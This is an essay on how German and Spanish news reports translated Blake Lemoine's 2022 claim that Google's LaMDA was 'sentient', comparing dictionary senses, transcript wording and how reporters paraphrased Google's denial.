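# How "sentient" was translated in German, Spanish and Chinese reports on Google's LaMDA

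## What Lemoine claimed in English, and what "sentient" meant

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a software engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's AI system LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) was sentient. Google had announced LaMDA in 2021 and used it internally to build chatbots. The company denied the claim, suspended Lemoine and dismissed him in July. German, Spanish and Chinese news reports variously translated "sentient" with words for consciousness, self-awareness, feelings or sentience, which are different properties. Judging whether a translation changed Lemoine's claim requires knowing what he claimed in English, where the meaning was already muddled.

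### The events of 2022

Lemoine worked in Google's Responsible AI organisation. In autumn 2021 he began testing whether LaMDA produced discriminatory or hateful language, according to Tiku's *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (2022), the Washington Post report that made the story public. LaMDA was a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which. It could adopt different personalities in different conversations. When Lemoine brought up religion, he noticed that its replies mentioned rights and personhood, and he pressed further.

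In March 2022 Lemoine and a collaborator he did not name interviewed LaMDA over several sessions. They combined the sessions into one document, Lemoine's *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (2022), which he shared with senior executives in April. A colleague called the title "a bit provocative". Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president, and Jen Gennai, the head of Responsible Innovation, looked into the claims and rejected them. On Monday 6 June Google put Lemoine on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy. By then he had invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and had spoken to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee. Before he lost access to his account, he wrote to an internal mailing list of 200 people with the subject line "LaMDA is sentient".

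Tiku's report appeared on 11 June, and Lemoine put the transcript online the same day. Google dismissed him on 22 July. He announced it a few hours later while recording a podcast with Kantrowitz, who reported it in *Google Fires Blake Lemoine, Engineer Who Called Its AI Sentient* (2022).

### Four properties that come apart

Sentience, as philosophers use the word, is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Consciousness is broader and covers any subjective experience. A philosophical reply to Lemoine in The Conversation listed colours, sounds and smells among conscious sensations, alongside pains and pleasures. A being that saw red but never liked or disliked anything would be conscious without being sentient. Self-awareness is awareness of oneself as a distinct being. Personhood is a moral or legal status that gives a being rights or a claim to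 be treated as a person.

Suppose a hen with a broken leg feels the pain but has no concept of itself, so it never thinks of the pain as its own. The hen is sentient, and therefore conscious, but it is not self-aware, and on most philosophical accounts it is not a person. A keeper who leaves it in pain for no good reason wrongs it. But nobody needs its consent to set the leg, and nobody can hold it responsible for its behaviour.

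Miriam Gorr, a doctoral student in the ethics of AI at the Technische Universität Dresden, pointed out in *AI & Human Interaction* (2023) that Lemoine had run several of these properties together. He had called LaMDA sentient, conscious and a person, which for an ethicist are "three distinct claims". Sentience is the usual ground for moral status, which means that a being's wellbeing matters for its own sake. Consciousness, in the sense of self-awareness and intentional action, is the basis of moral agency, the capacity to tell right from wrong and be accountable for one's actions. Personhood is often thought to bring the highest status and very strict rights. Immanuel Kant held that one must never treat a person merely as a means, and Harry Frankfurt held that a person must be able to examine and change their own motives. Gorr described the three as roughly nested, since personhood usually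 presupposes moral agency and moral agency presupposes moral status, so each claim is stronger than the one before. Gorr thought that none of the three was true of LaMDA.

Gorr noted that "consciousness", her middle term, can mean wakefulness, attention, intention, self-consciousness or phenomenal consciousness (having experiences at all). When she linked it to moral agency, she chose a sense that includes self-awareness. The phenomenal sense implies much less. "LaMDA is conscious" can therefore be a weaker or a stronger claim than "LaMDA is sentient", depending on how the reader understands "conscious", so a translator who replaces "sentient" with a word for consciousness may weaken or strengthen the claim.

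Lemoine's demands and actions best fit "sentient" in the sense of personhood. He wanted Google to seek LaMDA's consent before running experiments on it, and he found it a lawyer. The ability to feel pain would not by itself justify either. The philosopher Matthew Silk similarly wrote in *LaMDA, Lemoine, and the Problem with Sentience* (2022) that Lemoine's notion of sentience seemed to rest on an expansive idea of personhood. But Lemoine sometimes named the two separately. In a tweet of 14 June, which Dazed reproduced, he wrote that his opinions about LaMDA's "personhood and sentience" came from his religious beliefs.

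### The wording of the transcript

Lemoine came closest to defining "sentient" in the internal document's introduction, which he left out of the public transcript. He and his collaborator wrote there that LaMDA argues that it is sentient "because it has feelings, emotions and subjective experiences". That is close to the philosophers' sense, but in the same introduction they described the interview as LaMDA's case for why people should consider it a person.

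The interview, as Lemoine published it, opens with the same shift in terms. He tells LaMDA he assumes it would like more people at Google to know "that you're sentient", and asks if that is true. LaMDA agrees emphatically, but says that what it wants everyone to know is "that I am, in fact, a person". Neither interviewer remarks on the change from "sentient" to "person". The collaborator then asks about "the nature of your consciousness/sentience", using a slash to treat the two words as interchangeable. LaMDA repeats the slash and answers that it is aware of its existence, desires to learn more about the world, and feels "happy or sad at times". The first of these is self-awareness, the second is curiosity, and only the third is sentience.

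Lemoine marked his opening question as edited, so he may have originally typed something other than "sentient". He and the collaborator reworded some of their own prompts for readability but left LaMDA's replies unchanged. The question with the slash is not marked as edited.

The use of "sentient" is no more consistent in later passages. Lemoine asks what about its use of language makes LaMDA sentient, and then whether Eliza, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, was a person. He complains that false claims about "AI sentience" have made people sceptical, and in the next sentence says the interview is meant to convince more engineers "that you are a person". When he asks directly about feelings, the reply lists pleasure, joy, love, sadness and depression, which fits the narrow sense of sentience. When he asks for further evidence of sentience, the reply is about introspection. The line "I like being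 sentient" follows a description of being flooded with information, so "sentient" there is closest to "perceiving". Near the end of the conversation, LaMDA's reply instead uses "self-aware", dating its sense of a soul to some time after it "first became self-aware". The introduction to the internal document includes a promise to describe "what gaining sentience felt like", and this seems to be the passage Lemoine had in mind. If so, he read "self-aware" as another word for "sentient".

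LaMDA's replies are poor evidence about LaMDA. In a statement quoted by The Conversation, a Google spokeswoman said the system "tends to follow along with prompts and leading questions", and the copied slash looks like a minor case of that. When Tiku asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine's explanation was that she had never treated it like one. The replies are still useful for a study of translation, because their English wording is fixed and any foreign reporter could read it.

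### Google's denial and the American reports

Google consistently used the word "sentient" in its first denial. Its spokesperson Brian Gabriel told the Washington Post that a team including ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns, and that the company had told Lemoine it had found "no evidence that LaMDA was sentient" and a great deal to suggest that it was not. Gabriel said some researchers were considering "the long-term possibility of sentient or general AI", but that it made no sense to do so by "anthropomorphizing today's conversational models, which are not sentient". He did not use "conscious" or "self-aware" in these statements. He did pair "sentient" with "general AI", which usually means a system with abilities as broad as a human's. General AI is therefore a matter of competence, whereas a being can feel pain without being very competent.

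American reporters and the news agencies paraphrased more freely. Deccan Herald in India ran the New York Times report as *Google sidelines engineer who claims its LaMDA AI is sentient*. Michigan Public carried a story from the American public broadcaster NPR as *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient' thinks a chatbot…* (2022). The Times of Israel ran an English report from the French news agency AFP as *Is it alive?* (2022). In July Reuters reported the dismissal, for example in Dawn's *Google fires software engineer who claimed its AI chatbot is sentient* (2022).

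| Report | Lemoine's claim | Google's denial |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post (Tiku) | "sentient"; "a person"; "come to life" | "no evidence that LaMDA was sentient" (quotation) |
| New York Times (Deccan Herald) | "sentient"; "consciousness and a soul" | "did not have consciousness" (paraphrase); "not sentient" (quotation) |
| NPR (Michigan Public) | "appears to have consciousness"; "a soul" | nobody else "has claimed it appears to be alive" (paraphrase); "not sentient" (quotation) |
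| AFP (The Times of Israel) | "sentient"; "human-like consciousness" | "downplaying whether LaMDA is self-aware" (paraphrase) |
| Reuters, July (Dawn) | "a self-aware person" | "wholly unfounded" (quotation) |

The right-hand column is more telling, because these reporters were all summarising Google's own statements. The New York Times reported that Google denied consciousness, just before quoting Gabriel on sentience. AFP reported that Google played down self-awareness, then quoted a passage about systems that imitate the exchanges "found in millions of sentences", which does not mention self-awareness. NPR used "alive" to summarise a sentence that Gorr quoted in full: Google was not aware of anyone else making such "wide-ranging assertions, or anthropomorphizing LaMDA the way Blake has".

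Google's July statement, quoted at length in Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*, refers to "Blake's claims that LaMDA is sentient". Reuters described this in its first sentence as a claim about a self-aware person, while Dawn's editors used "sentient" in their headline for the same story. A CNN report on the site of the Los Angeles station ABC7 describes LaMDA as becoming sentient in one sentence and reaching "a level of consciousness" in the next. A foreign journalist who wrote "self-awareness" that weekend may therefore have been translating Reuters correctly.

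Jeremy Kahn of Fortune was more careful than most. In *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* (2022), he wrote that LaMDA cannot feel, "which is the definition of sentience", but added that it has no thoughts and no sense of self, as if denying sentience required denying those too. Kahn also quoted Miles Brundage, a researcher at OpenAI, who took the affair as evidence of "how prone some folks are to conflate" creativity, intelligence and consciousness.

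Many English speakers were unsure of the word themselves. Merriam-Webster's *Word of the Year 2022* (2022) reports that lookups of "sentient" rose 480% in June. It attributes the rise to an engineer's claim that a chatbot had developed, in the dictionary's words, "a human-like consciousness".

### The science-fiction sense

Most of these paraphrases suggest a mind like a person's, probably because of a second sense of "sentient" that English speakers know from science fiction. In "The Measure of a Man", a 1989 episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, a hearing is held to decide whether an android is property. The scientist who wants to dismantle him gives intelligence, self-awareness and consciousness as the three criteria for sentience, and leaves out pleasure and pain. In this sense a pig is not sentient, although it can suffer. A robot that knew it existed and could reason about its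 future might be sentient even if it never felt pain.

Journalists linked Lemoine's claim to science fiction from the start. Tiku mentioned the sentient robots of dystopian fiction, and The Economist's *Could artificial intelligence become sentient?* called the idea one of the genre's oldest tropes. *Google's 'sentient' AI*, an English-language article by the German broadcaster DW, blended the popular and philosophers' senses of "sentient", explaining the claim as meaning that LaMDA had a child's "perception and ability to think and feel". So a translator who chose a word for self-awareness may have correctly understood the popular English sense, rather than using the philosophers' one.

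### A control: animals in European law

It is also possible that German and Spanish lacked a convenient word for "sentient", which would make some shift in meaning unavoidable. The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is useful for checking this because it applies "sentient" to animals, where the word cannot have its science-fiction sense. In the English text, Article 13 requires the Union and its member states to pay full regard to animal welfare in certain policies "since animals are sentient beings" (European Union, 2016).

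The German text, in the European Union's *Konsolidierte Fassung des Vertrags über die Arbeitsweise der Europäischen Union* (2020), uses "fühlende Wesen", literally "feeling beings". The Spanish text, in the Official Journal (European Union, 2010), uses "seres sensibles". Spanish "sensible" means able to feel, or sensitive, unlike the English word "sensible". Neither phrase refers to consciousness or the self.

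Well before 2022, German and Spanish both had an established official translation of "sentient" that centred on feeling, so no journalist had to write "consciousness" for lack of an alternative. The treaty does not settle which word was right for LaMDA, because its drafters were writing about livestock and laboratory animals, and a reporter might reasonably have decided that Lemoine meant more than the capacity to feel. It also provides no comparison for Chinese, which is not among its 24 official language versions.

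### How to test a translation

The test for each language is to find the English phrase that the journalist was translating or summarising and compare it with the journalist's wording. The last step is to ask which claim a reader would have taken from the report: that LaMDA could feel, that it had experiences of some kind, that it knew itself, or that it was a person.

Titles and direct quotations can be compared directly with their translations, because each has one English form. Examples are the title "Is LaMDA Sentient?", the subject line "LaMDA is sentient", Gabriel's "which are not sentient" and LaMDA's replies in the transcript. Paraphrases are weaker evidence, because journalists rarely name the English sentence behind them. If a German reporter used "Bewusstsein" (consciousness) to translate the title of Lemoine's document, the translation changed the meaning, but if the reporter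 used it for the New York Times's "consciousness and a soul", the English report had already made the change.

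## German reports: "Bewusstsein" and "empfindungsfähig"

Three German texts on LaMDA, from a weekly newspaper, a business magazine and an IT company, described Lemoine's claim in terms of consciousness or personhood, although German has ordinary words for the capacity to feel. These texts are too few to show what most German-language media wrote. But the newspaper translated lines from the transcript, so readers can compare its wording directly with the English.

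### What the German words cover

"Bewusstsein" is the standard German word for consciousness. Langenscheidt's *English-German translation for "consciousness"* gives it both for being awake, as in "das Bewusstsein verlieren" (to lose consciousness), and for all of a person's thoughts and feelings. The second sense includes pleasure and pain but is not limited to them. The word can also mean self-awareness, which is more demanding, and the first definition on the spelling site Plainspell is knowledge of one's own existence. "Bewusstsein" is therefore about as ambiguous as "consciousness" in English.

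"Selbstbewusstsein" adds "selbst" (self) to "Bewusstsein". Philosophers and psychologists use it for self-awareness, according to Langenscheidt's entry for "self-awareness", but in everyday German it usually means confidence or pride. In one of Langenscheidt's examples, a person's self-confidence has taken a knock, and in another, a speaker in the European Parliament wants the Union to have more self-confidence. The schoolbook publisher Klett points out that German has one word where English has two, but it assigns the sense of confidence to "self-consciousness", which in everyday English means nearly the opposite, an awkward worry about how one looks to others.

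"Empfindungsfähig" joins "Empfindung" (sensation or feeling) to "fähig" (able). Langenscheidt translates it into Italian with words that mean "capable of feelings" and "sensitive". German animal ethicists use the noun "Empfindungsfähigkeit" for the capacity that makes an animal's suffering matter morally. The word is slightly broader than "sentient" as philosophers use it, because an Empfindung can be a neutral sensation, such as warmth. "Fühlend" (feeling), the word in the German text of the EU treaty, is just as close to "sentient". Langenscheidt translates it into English as "feeling" or "sentient", and in literary use as "compassionate".

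A German journalist who looked up "sentience" would have found a word for feeling. Langenscheidt's entry lists "Gefühl" (feeling), "Empfindung" (sensation) and "Empfindungsvermögen" (the faculty of sensation), but not "Bewusstsein". Lingoland's *Bedeutung des Wortes sentient auf Deutsch*, an entry in a minor learner's dictionary, gives "bewusst" (conscious) as a second translation of "sentient", but it uses "empfindungsfähig" in its example about a film with a "sentient computer".

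### Jungle World, sentence by sentence

Svenna Triebler's *Ich rechne, also bin ich?* (2022) appeared in issue 27 of the Berlin weekly Jungle World. The headline, "I compute, therefore I am?", plays on Descartes, and the line above it is about doubts that artificial intelligence is intelligent. Thinking and intelligence therefore come up before any mention of consciousness or feeling.

The article opens with LaMDA's line "Ich fühle mich, als würde ich in eine unbekannte Zukunft stürzen", followed by a clause about great dangers. In the English that DW quoted, LaMDA feels like it is "falling forward into an unknown future that holds great danger". "Stürzen" (to plunge) is a little more dramatic than "falling forward", but the translation is close and keeps the verb of feeling. LaMDA was answering Lemoine's request to describe one of the new feelings that it could not explain perfectly in human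 language. Triebler omits this context and instead jokes that the sentence will speak to many people, so readers do not learn that LaMDA was describing a supposed emotion.

Triebler reports Lemoine's claim that LaMDA "habe Bewusstsein entwickelt" (had developed consciousness). The verb form "habe" marks this as reported speech, not Triebler's own claim. Triebler does not name an English source. The phrase could be a translation of "had become sentient", but it could equally come from the New York Times's "consciousness and a soul" or NPR's "appears to have consciousness", so it doesn't prove that the meaning changed in translation.

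The next sentence is better evidence, because it quotes LaMDA. Scientific American's *Google Engineer Claims AI Chatbot Is Sentient* has the English:

| English | Triebler's German | Literal meaning of the German |
|---|---|---|
| "The nature of my consciousness/sentience is" | "Die Art und Weise meines Bewusstseins ist" | The manner of my consciousness is |
| "that I am aware of my existence" | "dass ich mir meiner Existenz bewusst bin" | that I am conscious of my existence |
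| "I desire to know more about the world" | "dass ich den Drang habe, mehr über die Welt zu lernen" | that I have the urge to learn more about the world |
| "and I feel happy or sad at times" | "und dass ich mich manchmal glücklich oder traurig fühle" | and that I sometimes feel happy or sad |

Triebler dropped "sentience" along with the slash, possibly in part because of German grammar. "Bewusstsein" is neuter and "Empfindungsfähigkeit" is feminine, so they need different forms of "my". A faithful version would be "meines Bewusstseins/meiner Empfindungsfähigkeit", which is clumsy for a newspaper.

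The three clauses that follow explain two terms in the English but only "Bewusstsein" in the German. The German also ties consciousness more closely to self-awareness, because "bewusst" and "Bewusstsein" share a root, unlike "aware" and "consciousness". The first clause therefore reads almost like a definition: my consciousness is that I am conscious of my existence. The German translates the clause about feeling happy or sad in full, so readers still learn that LaMDA claimed to have pleasant and unpleasant feelings, but not that the English had a separate word for the capacity to have them.

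Triebler then writes that LaMDA even expressed fear "vor dem Tod beziehungsweise dem Abschalten" (of death, or rather of being switched off). Fear is unpleasant, so this too is a claim to sentience in the narrow sense. Triebler immediately compares LaMDA to HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills its crew to preserve itself. The comparison is about whether such a machine would be dangerous, not whether it could suffer.

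The largest change may be in a later parenthesis, where Triebler writes that Lemoine says he recognised "LaMDAs Bewusstsein" on the basis of his spiritual convictions. If the source was his tweet about LaMDA's "personhood and sentience", "Bewusstsein" ("consciousness") replaced both terms. Triebler conveys the claim of personhood only indirectly, by reporting that Lemoine hired a lawyer for the AI and insists he did so on its instructions.

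Triebler does not quote Google's denial. The counterarguments come instead from AI experts, who object that text generators only predict which words are likely to follow. The researcher Janelle Shane had shown that GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, could argue just as convincingly that it was a squirrel. The experts' objection applies equally to claims of consciousness, feelings, self-awareness and personhood, because if it is right, the replies are not evidence for any of them. The choice of "Bewusstsein" therefore hardly affects the rebuttal.

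"Bewusstsein" is clearly the best word in the last sentence. Triebler sees the real danger in systems that absorb human prejudice from their training data, and writes that this requires "keinerlei Bewusstsein" (no consciousness at all). "Empfindungsfähigkeit" would be odd there, because nobody thinks a program must be able to feel pain to discriminate.

### Descartes at heise, a person at Business Punk

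Pina Merkert's *LaMDA, AI and Consciousness*, a comment that the German technology site heise published in German and English, also treats the affair as a dispute about consciousness. The English version does not contain the word "sentient". It is good evidence of how Merkert understood the dispute, but only indirect evidence of the German wording, where "Bewusstsein" would be the obvious counterpart to "consciousness".

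Merkert starts from Descartes. "I think, therefore I am" makes each of us certain of our own existence, and "We are aware of ourselves so we have consciousness". We cannot prove that other people are conscious, but we assume it because they look and behave as we do. Merkert adds, crediting Wittgenstein, that we have no conditions for calling a machine conscious because nobody has defined the concept well enough. In Merkert's account, Lemoine judged LaMDA by its behaviour, just as he judges everyone else, while Google's experts knew where the program's parameters came from and saw it as a tool. Merkert sides with neither completely, because nobody knows what human thought does that a neural network does not.

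The problem of other minds applies to pain as much as to thought, so Merkert could have made a similar argument about sentience, but with different evidence. Merkert asks why we should credit a ranting man on the underground with consciousness and deny it to an eloquent AI. Eloquence and self-reflection are tempting evidence that a mind thinks about itself, but much weaker evidence that it can suffer, which a hen can do without any eloquence. By using Descartes to ask about consciousness, Merkert made LaMDA's fluency look more relevant than it would have been to a question about feeling.

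The computer scientist Damian Borth of the University of St.Gallen, in German-speaking Switzerland, mixes the terms more freely. The title of Borth's *LaMDA* (2022), in its English text, asks whether an AI can "develop consciousness", while the introduction says that LaMDA reportedly "has become sentient". Borth also substitutes "consciousness" for "sentient" when describing Lemoine's online article, "Is LaMDA Sentient?", as being about whether LaMDA "has developed consciousness". Borth discusses feelings too, objecting that an AI can express emotions without having them, as actors do.

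Business Punk's *Debatte wegen Google-KI* has the question "Ist LaMDA eine Person?" (Is LaMDA a person?) in its headline and reports Lemoine's strongest claim, that people should treat LaMDA as one. It explains that Google would then need LaMDA's agreement to experiments and could not simply test it like a product, which matches what Lemoine demanded. The article is less accurate about his suspension, which it attributes to his views. Google's stated reason was that he had breached confidentiality.

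The magazine left "sentient" untranslated. It printed five extracts from the transcript in English, including Lemoine's question about whether LaMDA was "sentient", and also quoted in English Google's statement that today's conversational models "are not sentient". The German text between these quotations had no equivalent for the word. It described LaMDA's replies as "gefühlvoll" (full of feeling) and reported broad agreement among experts that one must distinguish a good imitation of conversation from "echtem Selbstbewusstsein" (genuine self-awareness).

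"Echtes Selbstbewusstsein" can also mean real confidence, but the article contrasts it with imitation, so here it means real self-awareness. Readers with little English would conclude that Lemoine thought LaMDA was a person and that experts denied it was self-aware, and only those with good English would see that Google had denied something else. Business Punk did not mistranslate "sentient", but German readers had to work out how it related to "Person" and "Selbstbewusstsein".

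### "Empfindungsfähig" without a clearer distinction

A page on the German website of TCS, an Indian IT company, does use "empfindungsfähig". The page discusses GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so it is later than the news reports. It begins with the debate about whether machines have "Empfindungen" and gives the LaMDA affair as an example. But in its account, Lemoine claimed that LaMDA "habe ein Bewusstsein entwickelt", which is almost exactly Triebler's phrase.

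The vocabulary keeps changing after that. Under a heading about whether "empfindungsfähige" machines are an illusion, the writer answers that machine empathy is an illusion because machines have no feelings. But empathy is a response to the feelings of others, and a being can suffer without it. The writer then argues that passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation, does not prove "ein Bewusstsein". The writer also calls self-aware machines wishful thinking, and concludes that large datasets and a clever algorithm do not make a machine "empfindungsfähig". The article thus treats feeling, empathy, consciousness and self-awareness as one thing that machines lack, even though it uses the closest German word for "sentient".

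### Was "Bewusstsein" a mistake?

The argument against "Bewusstsein" is that the word leaves out pleasure and suffering, and therefore the question of whether experiments on LaMDA could be cruel. Some English-language writers made the narrow meaning of "sentient" explicit. *What should we do if a chatbot has thoughts and feelings* (2022), an opinion article in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, explains the word as "capable of feeling". "Empfindungsfähig" is an exact translation for this meaning, and "Bewusstsein" would be wrong.

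Other English writers used "sentient" more broadly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) explained it to readers as "meaning it can think and has feelings". "Empfindungsfähig" covers only the feelings, while "Bewusstsein", in the sense of a person's thoughts and feelings, covers both. Philosophers also switched between "sentient" and "conscious". The Conversation's *Is Google's LaMDA conscious?* begins by reporting a claim that LaMDA was sentient. In a single sentence, an English article from the German broadcaster DW described the robot in the film *Short Circuit* as gaining "consciousness" and then trying to convince people of "his sentience".

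Translating "sentient" with a German word for feeling can also be a mistake. Langenscheidt's entry for "sentient" quotes a TED talk in which the speaker can pick a species on a planet "and then make them sentient". The speaker presumably means giving the species minds like ours, since most animals can already feel. The German version uses "empfindsam", which means sensitive or tender-hearted, so the species seems to become more delicate rather than more intelligent. "Empfindungsfähig" would have sounded less odd for LaMDA, but it would have understated Lemoine's position. The word applies even to a hen, whereas Lemoine wanted LaMDA to have a lawyer and a say in Google's experiments.

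"Habe Bewusstsein entwickelt" is a defensible summary of what Lemoine believed, and English-language reporters had already written much the same. "Bewusstsein" is harder to defend as a translation of "consciousness/sentience", because Triebler could have kept both terms by writing "Bewusstsein und Empfindungsfähigkeit". The loss there is small, because the same sentence goes on to mention LaMDA's happiness and sadness, but it may be greater in the remark about Lemoine's spiritual convictions.

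## Spanish reports: "sentimientos", "conciencia" and "sintiente"

Several Latin American outlets carried a report that translates the title of Lemoine's document as "¿Tiene LaMDA sentimientos?" (Does LaMDA have feelings?). Later in the report, Google replies that its systems have no "consciencia" (consciousness). Google therefore appears to deny a different claim from the one Lemoine made, although both used "sentient" in English.

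### What the Spanish words cover

"Sentimientos" are emotions such as joy, love or grief. A Spanish speaker would normally call the pain of a broken leg a "dolor" or a "sensación", so "sentimientos" is narrower than "sentience" as philosophers use the term.

"Conciencia" has a moral meaning that "Bewusstsein" lacks. SpanishDict, an online dictionary, translates it as both "consciousness" and "conscience", so the same word is used when a patient loses consciousness and when a thief has a bad conscience. The variant "consciencia" means only consciousness. The Royal Spanish Academy has told users of X that the two forms do not always mean the same thing, according to El Cronista's *La RAE aclara cómo se escribe correctamente esta palabra*. The adjective "consciente" means conscious, or aware of something.

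The Spanish text of the EU treaty uses "sensible" for "sentient", but in everyday Spanish the word more often describes a sensitive person, so "LaMDA es sensible" could sound like a remark about its temperament.

The closest Spanish word to "sentient" is "sintiente", from "sentir" (to feel), with the variant "sentiente". In 2020 neither was in the Academy's dictionary, according to *Words about emotions part 7* (2020), a blog post on related English and Spanish words. But the Academy's 2005 guide to doubtful usage had accepted both as equivalents of "sentient". LangUp's vocabulary entry *sentient* also attributes "sentiente" to Fundéu, a foundation that advises Spanish-speaking journalists on usage. If that is right, a journalist seeking advice could have found an approved word, though many readers would not have known it.

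LangUp gives three groups of translations for "sentient". "Sensible" is for a being that has sensations, thoughts or feelings, "consciente" for one that consciously perceives, and "sapiente" for one with human-like awareness and intelligence. LangUp illustrates "sapiente" with a sentence about Lemoine and LaMDA. LangUp is a weak authority, but "sapiente" fits the science-fiction sense of "sentient" better than any word for feeling.

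### "¿Tiene LaMDA sentimientos?"

Palco Quintanarroense in Mexico and El Venezolano (2022) printed the report almost word for word. The shared wording suggests that it came from a news agency, and the Spanish agency EFE is a plausible guess, but neither paper names an agency.

The report credits the New York Times, and much of it closely follows the Times article that Deccan Herald reprinted. That article also appeared under its reporters' names, as Grant and Metz's *Sentient AI capable of discrimination* (2022). The English article begins with the claim that Google's AI "is sentient", while the Spanish report begins with an engineer who said it was "capaz de tener sentimientos" (capable of having feelings). The title of Lemoine's document changes in the same way. Because the title has only one English form, its change of meaning arose in translation.

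The translator had some grounds for using "sentimientos". Lemoine listed feelings first when he summarised why LaMDA considered itself sentient. The LaMDA passage quoted in the report also contains the phrase "new feelings", so "nuevos sentimientos" is exact there. The Spanish report also keeps Lemoine's request to describe one of those feelings, a request that Triebler left out in German. But it omits LaMDA's statement that it is a person and Lemoine's demand that Google seek LaMDA's consent to experiments, which reduces his claim to one about emotions.

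The Spanish wording of Google's denial, "No tienen consciencia", exactly translates the New York Times's paraphrase, "did not have consciousness", so the American reporters had already replaced "sentient". The Times went on to quote Google's spokesperson, Brian Gabriel, saying that today's conversational models "are not sentient", but the Spanish report cuts the quotation off just before that sentence. It also omits Lemoine's belief, reported in the Times, that LaMDA had "consciousness and a soul".

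In the English article, Lemoine said LaMDA was sentient and had consciousness, and Google denied both. The Spanish report combines Lemoine's claim about sentience with Google's denial of consciousness.

Whether this misled anyone depends on how they understood "consciencia". If it means having any experience at all, a system without it cannot feel joy or fear, so Google's denial contradicts Lemoine's claim. But feeling does not require self-awareness, so if the word means that, the denial and the claim could both be true, and a suspicious reader might have thought that Google had avoided the question.

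According to the report's last sentence, most experts believe that the industry is very far from "sensibilidad informática", a translation of the New York Times's "computing sentience". The phrase is obscure in Spanish and might suggest sensitive equipment. The report doesn't explain that "sentimientos" at the beginning and "sensibilidad" at the end translate English words from the same family.

Other outlets added their own terms. The Argentine site Notife ran the report as *Google suspendió a uno de sus ingenieros* (2022), with a headline in which the engineer claims that an AI "tiene vida" (is alive). In Ecuador, Primicias' *LaMDA, el programa de Google que podría sentir y hablar* rewrote the text and inserted the subheading "¿Tiene LaMDA consciencia?" above Google's denial. The subheading has the same form as the translated title, so readers could easily have taken feelings and consciousness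 to be the same thing.

### From Spanish back into English

The bilingual news site El American published an English article that matches the Spanish report line by line. It links to a Spanish version without describing itself as a translation, but the wording leaves little doubt:

| Original English | Spanish report | El American |
|---|---|---|
| "Is LaMDA Sentient?" | "¿Tiene LaMDA sentimientos?" | "Does LaMDA have feelings?" |
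| "did not have consciousness" | "no tienen consciencia" | "have no conscience" |
| "computing sentience" | "sensibilidad informática" | "computer sensitivity" |
| "have informed him" | "le he informado" | "I have informed him" |

The last row is the best evidence. Gabriel's statement began with "Our team" and continued, slightly ungrammatically, with "have informed him". The Spanish translator took this for the first person singular, as if Gabriel had personally informed Lemoine. El American repeats the mistake in an English quotation, attributing to Gabriel something he never said.

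The translation "have no conscience" changes the meaning most. In English, a company that says its systems have no conscience seems to admit that they have no scruples. The Spanish writer had used "consciencia", the spelling without the moral sense, but the English translator still chose "conscience".

However, if "conscience" is the only sign of Spanish in an English report, translation is possible but not proven. The Australian site Research Career used the headline *Google denies computer conscience* above a text that describes the chatbot as "sentient" and shows no other sign of translation. English-speaking editors can confuse "conscience" with "consciousness" without any Spanish influence.

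Bay Radio, an English-language station in Spain, also called Lemoine's document "Does LaMDA have feelings?". Its report, *Google's artificial intelligence has feelings, says a company engineer*, again quotes Gabriel as saying "I have informed him", and the "millions of sentences" in his original statement have become "millions of phrases", probably through the Spanish "frases". But Bay Radio reports that Google denied LaMDA could develop feelings. The denial therefore matches the claim, though it is further from Google's wording.

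### Consciousness and feeling together

BBC Mundo, the BBC's Spanish-language service, referred to both consciousness and feeling. The web address of a Dominican reprint preserves the phrase "cobró conciencia y siente" (gained consciousness and feels). An address cannot show quotation marks and may omit an attribution to Lemoine, so it does not show that the BBC stated the claim as fact. In the reprinted text, which explains how LaMDA works, Julio Gonzalo Arroyo, a Spanish professor of computing, compares the system's training to a game in which it guesses a missing word and then corrects itself, like a child checking the answers at the back of an exercise book.

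The BBC's English report, *Google engineer says Lamda AI system may have its own feelings*, was more cautious and named only feelings in its headline. The text mentions a possible "sentient mind", quotes Google's denial that LaMDA was sentient, and reports that many critics rejected the idea that such a system "could be conscious or have feelings". The pair in "cobró conciencia y siente" could therefore have come from the BBC's English or from "consciousness/sentience" in the transcript. If it came from the transcript, the Spanish keeps both terms, whereas Triebler kept only "Bewusstsein".

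The Mexican site Ecoosfera attributes a similar pair to the engineer in its headline, *Ingeniero asegura que Inteligencia Artificial cobró vida (tiene consciencia y sentimientos)*. "Cobró vida" means "came to life", close to the headline of the Washington Post report, and the parenthesis explains it as having consciousness and feelings. In the line below the headline, Ecoosfera attributes the claim of consciousness to the AI and states as fact that the AI wants people to consult it before experimenting on it.

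In Catalan, VilaWeb (2022) reported that Lemoine claimed LaMDA had "consciència pròpia" (its own consciousness) and could feel, but mentioned only "sentiments" (feelings) in Google's denial. This is roughly the reverse of the Spanish report, in which Google denied consciousness but did not mention feelings.

### La Voz and two meanings of "sensibilidad"

The Argentine newspaper La Voz reports that Lemoine concluded LaMDA "tiene conciencia" and can think and reason like a human being. The sentence closely resembles one in The Irish Times' *Google engineer put on leave after saying AI chatbot has become sentient* (2022), which says the chatbot "had become sentient and was thinking and reasoning like a human being". If La Voz worked from that wording, the translator replaced "sentient" with "conciencia" (consciousness). The translator would have been more likely to choose this word because "sentimientos"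 (feelings) would have fitted badly with thinking and reasoning.

La Voz's headline, judging by its web address, presents human emotions and thoughts as a finding. The article's first sentence attributes the finding to Lemoine, who "afirma haber detectado" (claims to have detected) them. Later, LaMDA describes itself as a person able to feel pleasure, love and sadness. Readers therefore learn about consciousness, emotion and personhood, but from different speakers.

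In the paraphrase of Google's denial, the company found no evidence of LaMDA's "presunta consciencia" (alleged consciousness), here spelled with "sc". In the quotation, Gabriel speaks of "una IA sensible o general" and says that current models "no son sensibles". "Sensible" is the correct dictionary translation of "sentient", but a reader who did not know the English could have taken Gabriel to mean that the models were insensitive.

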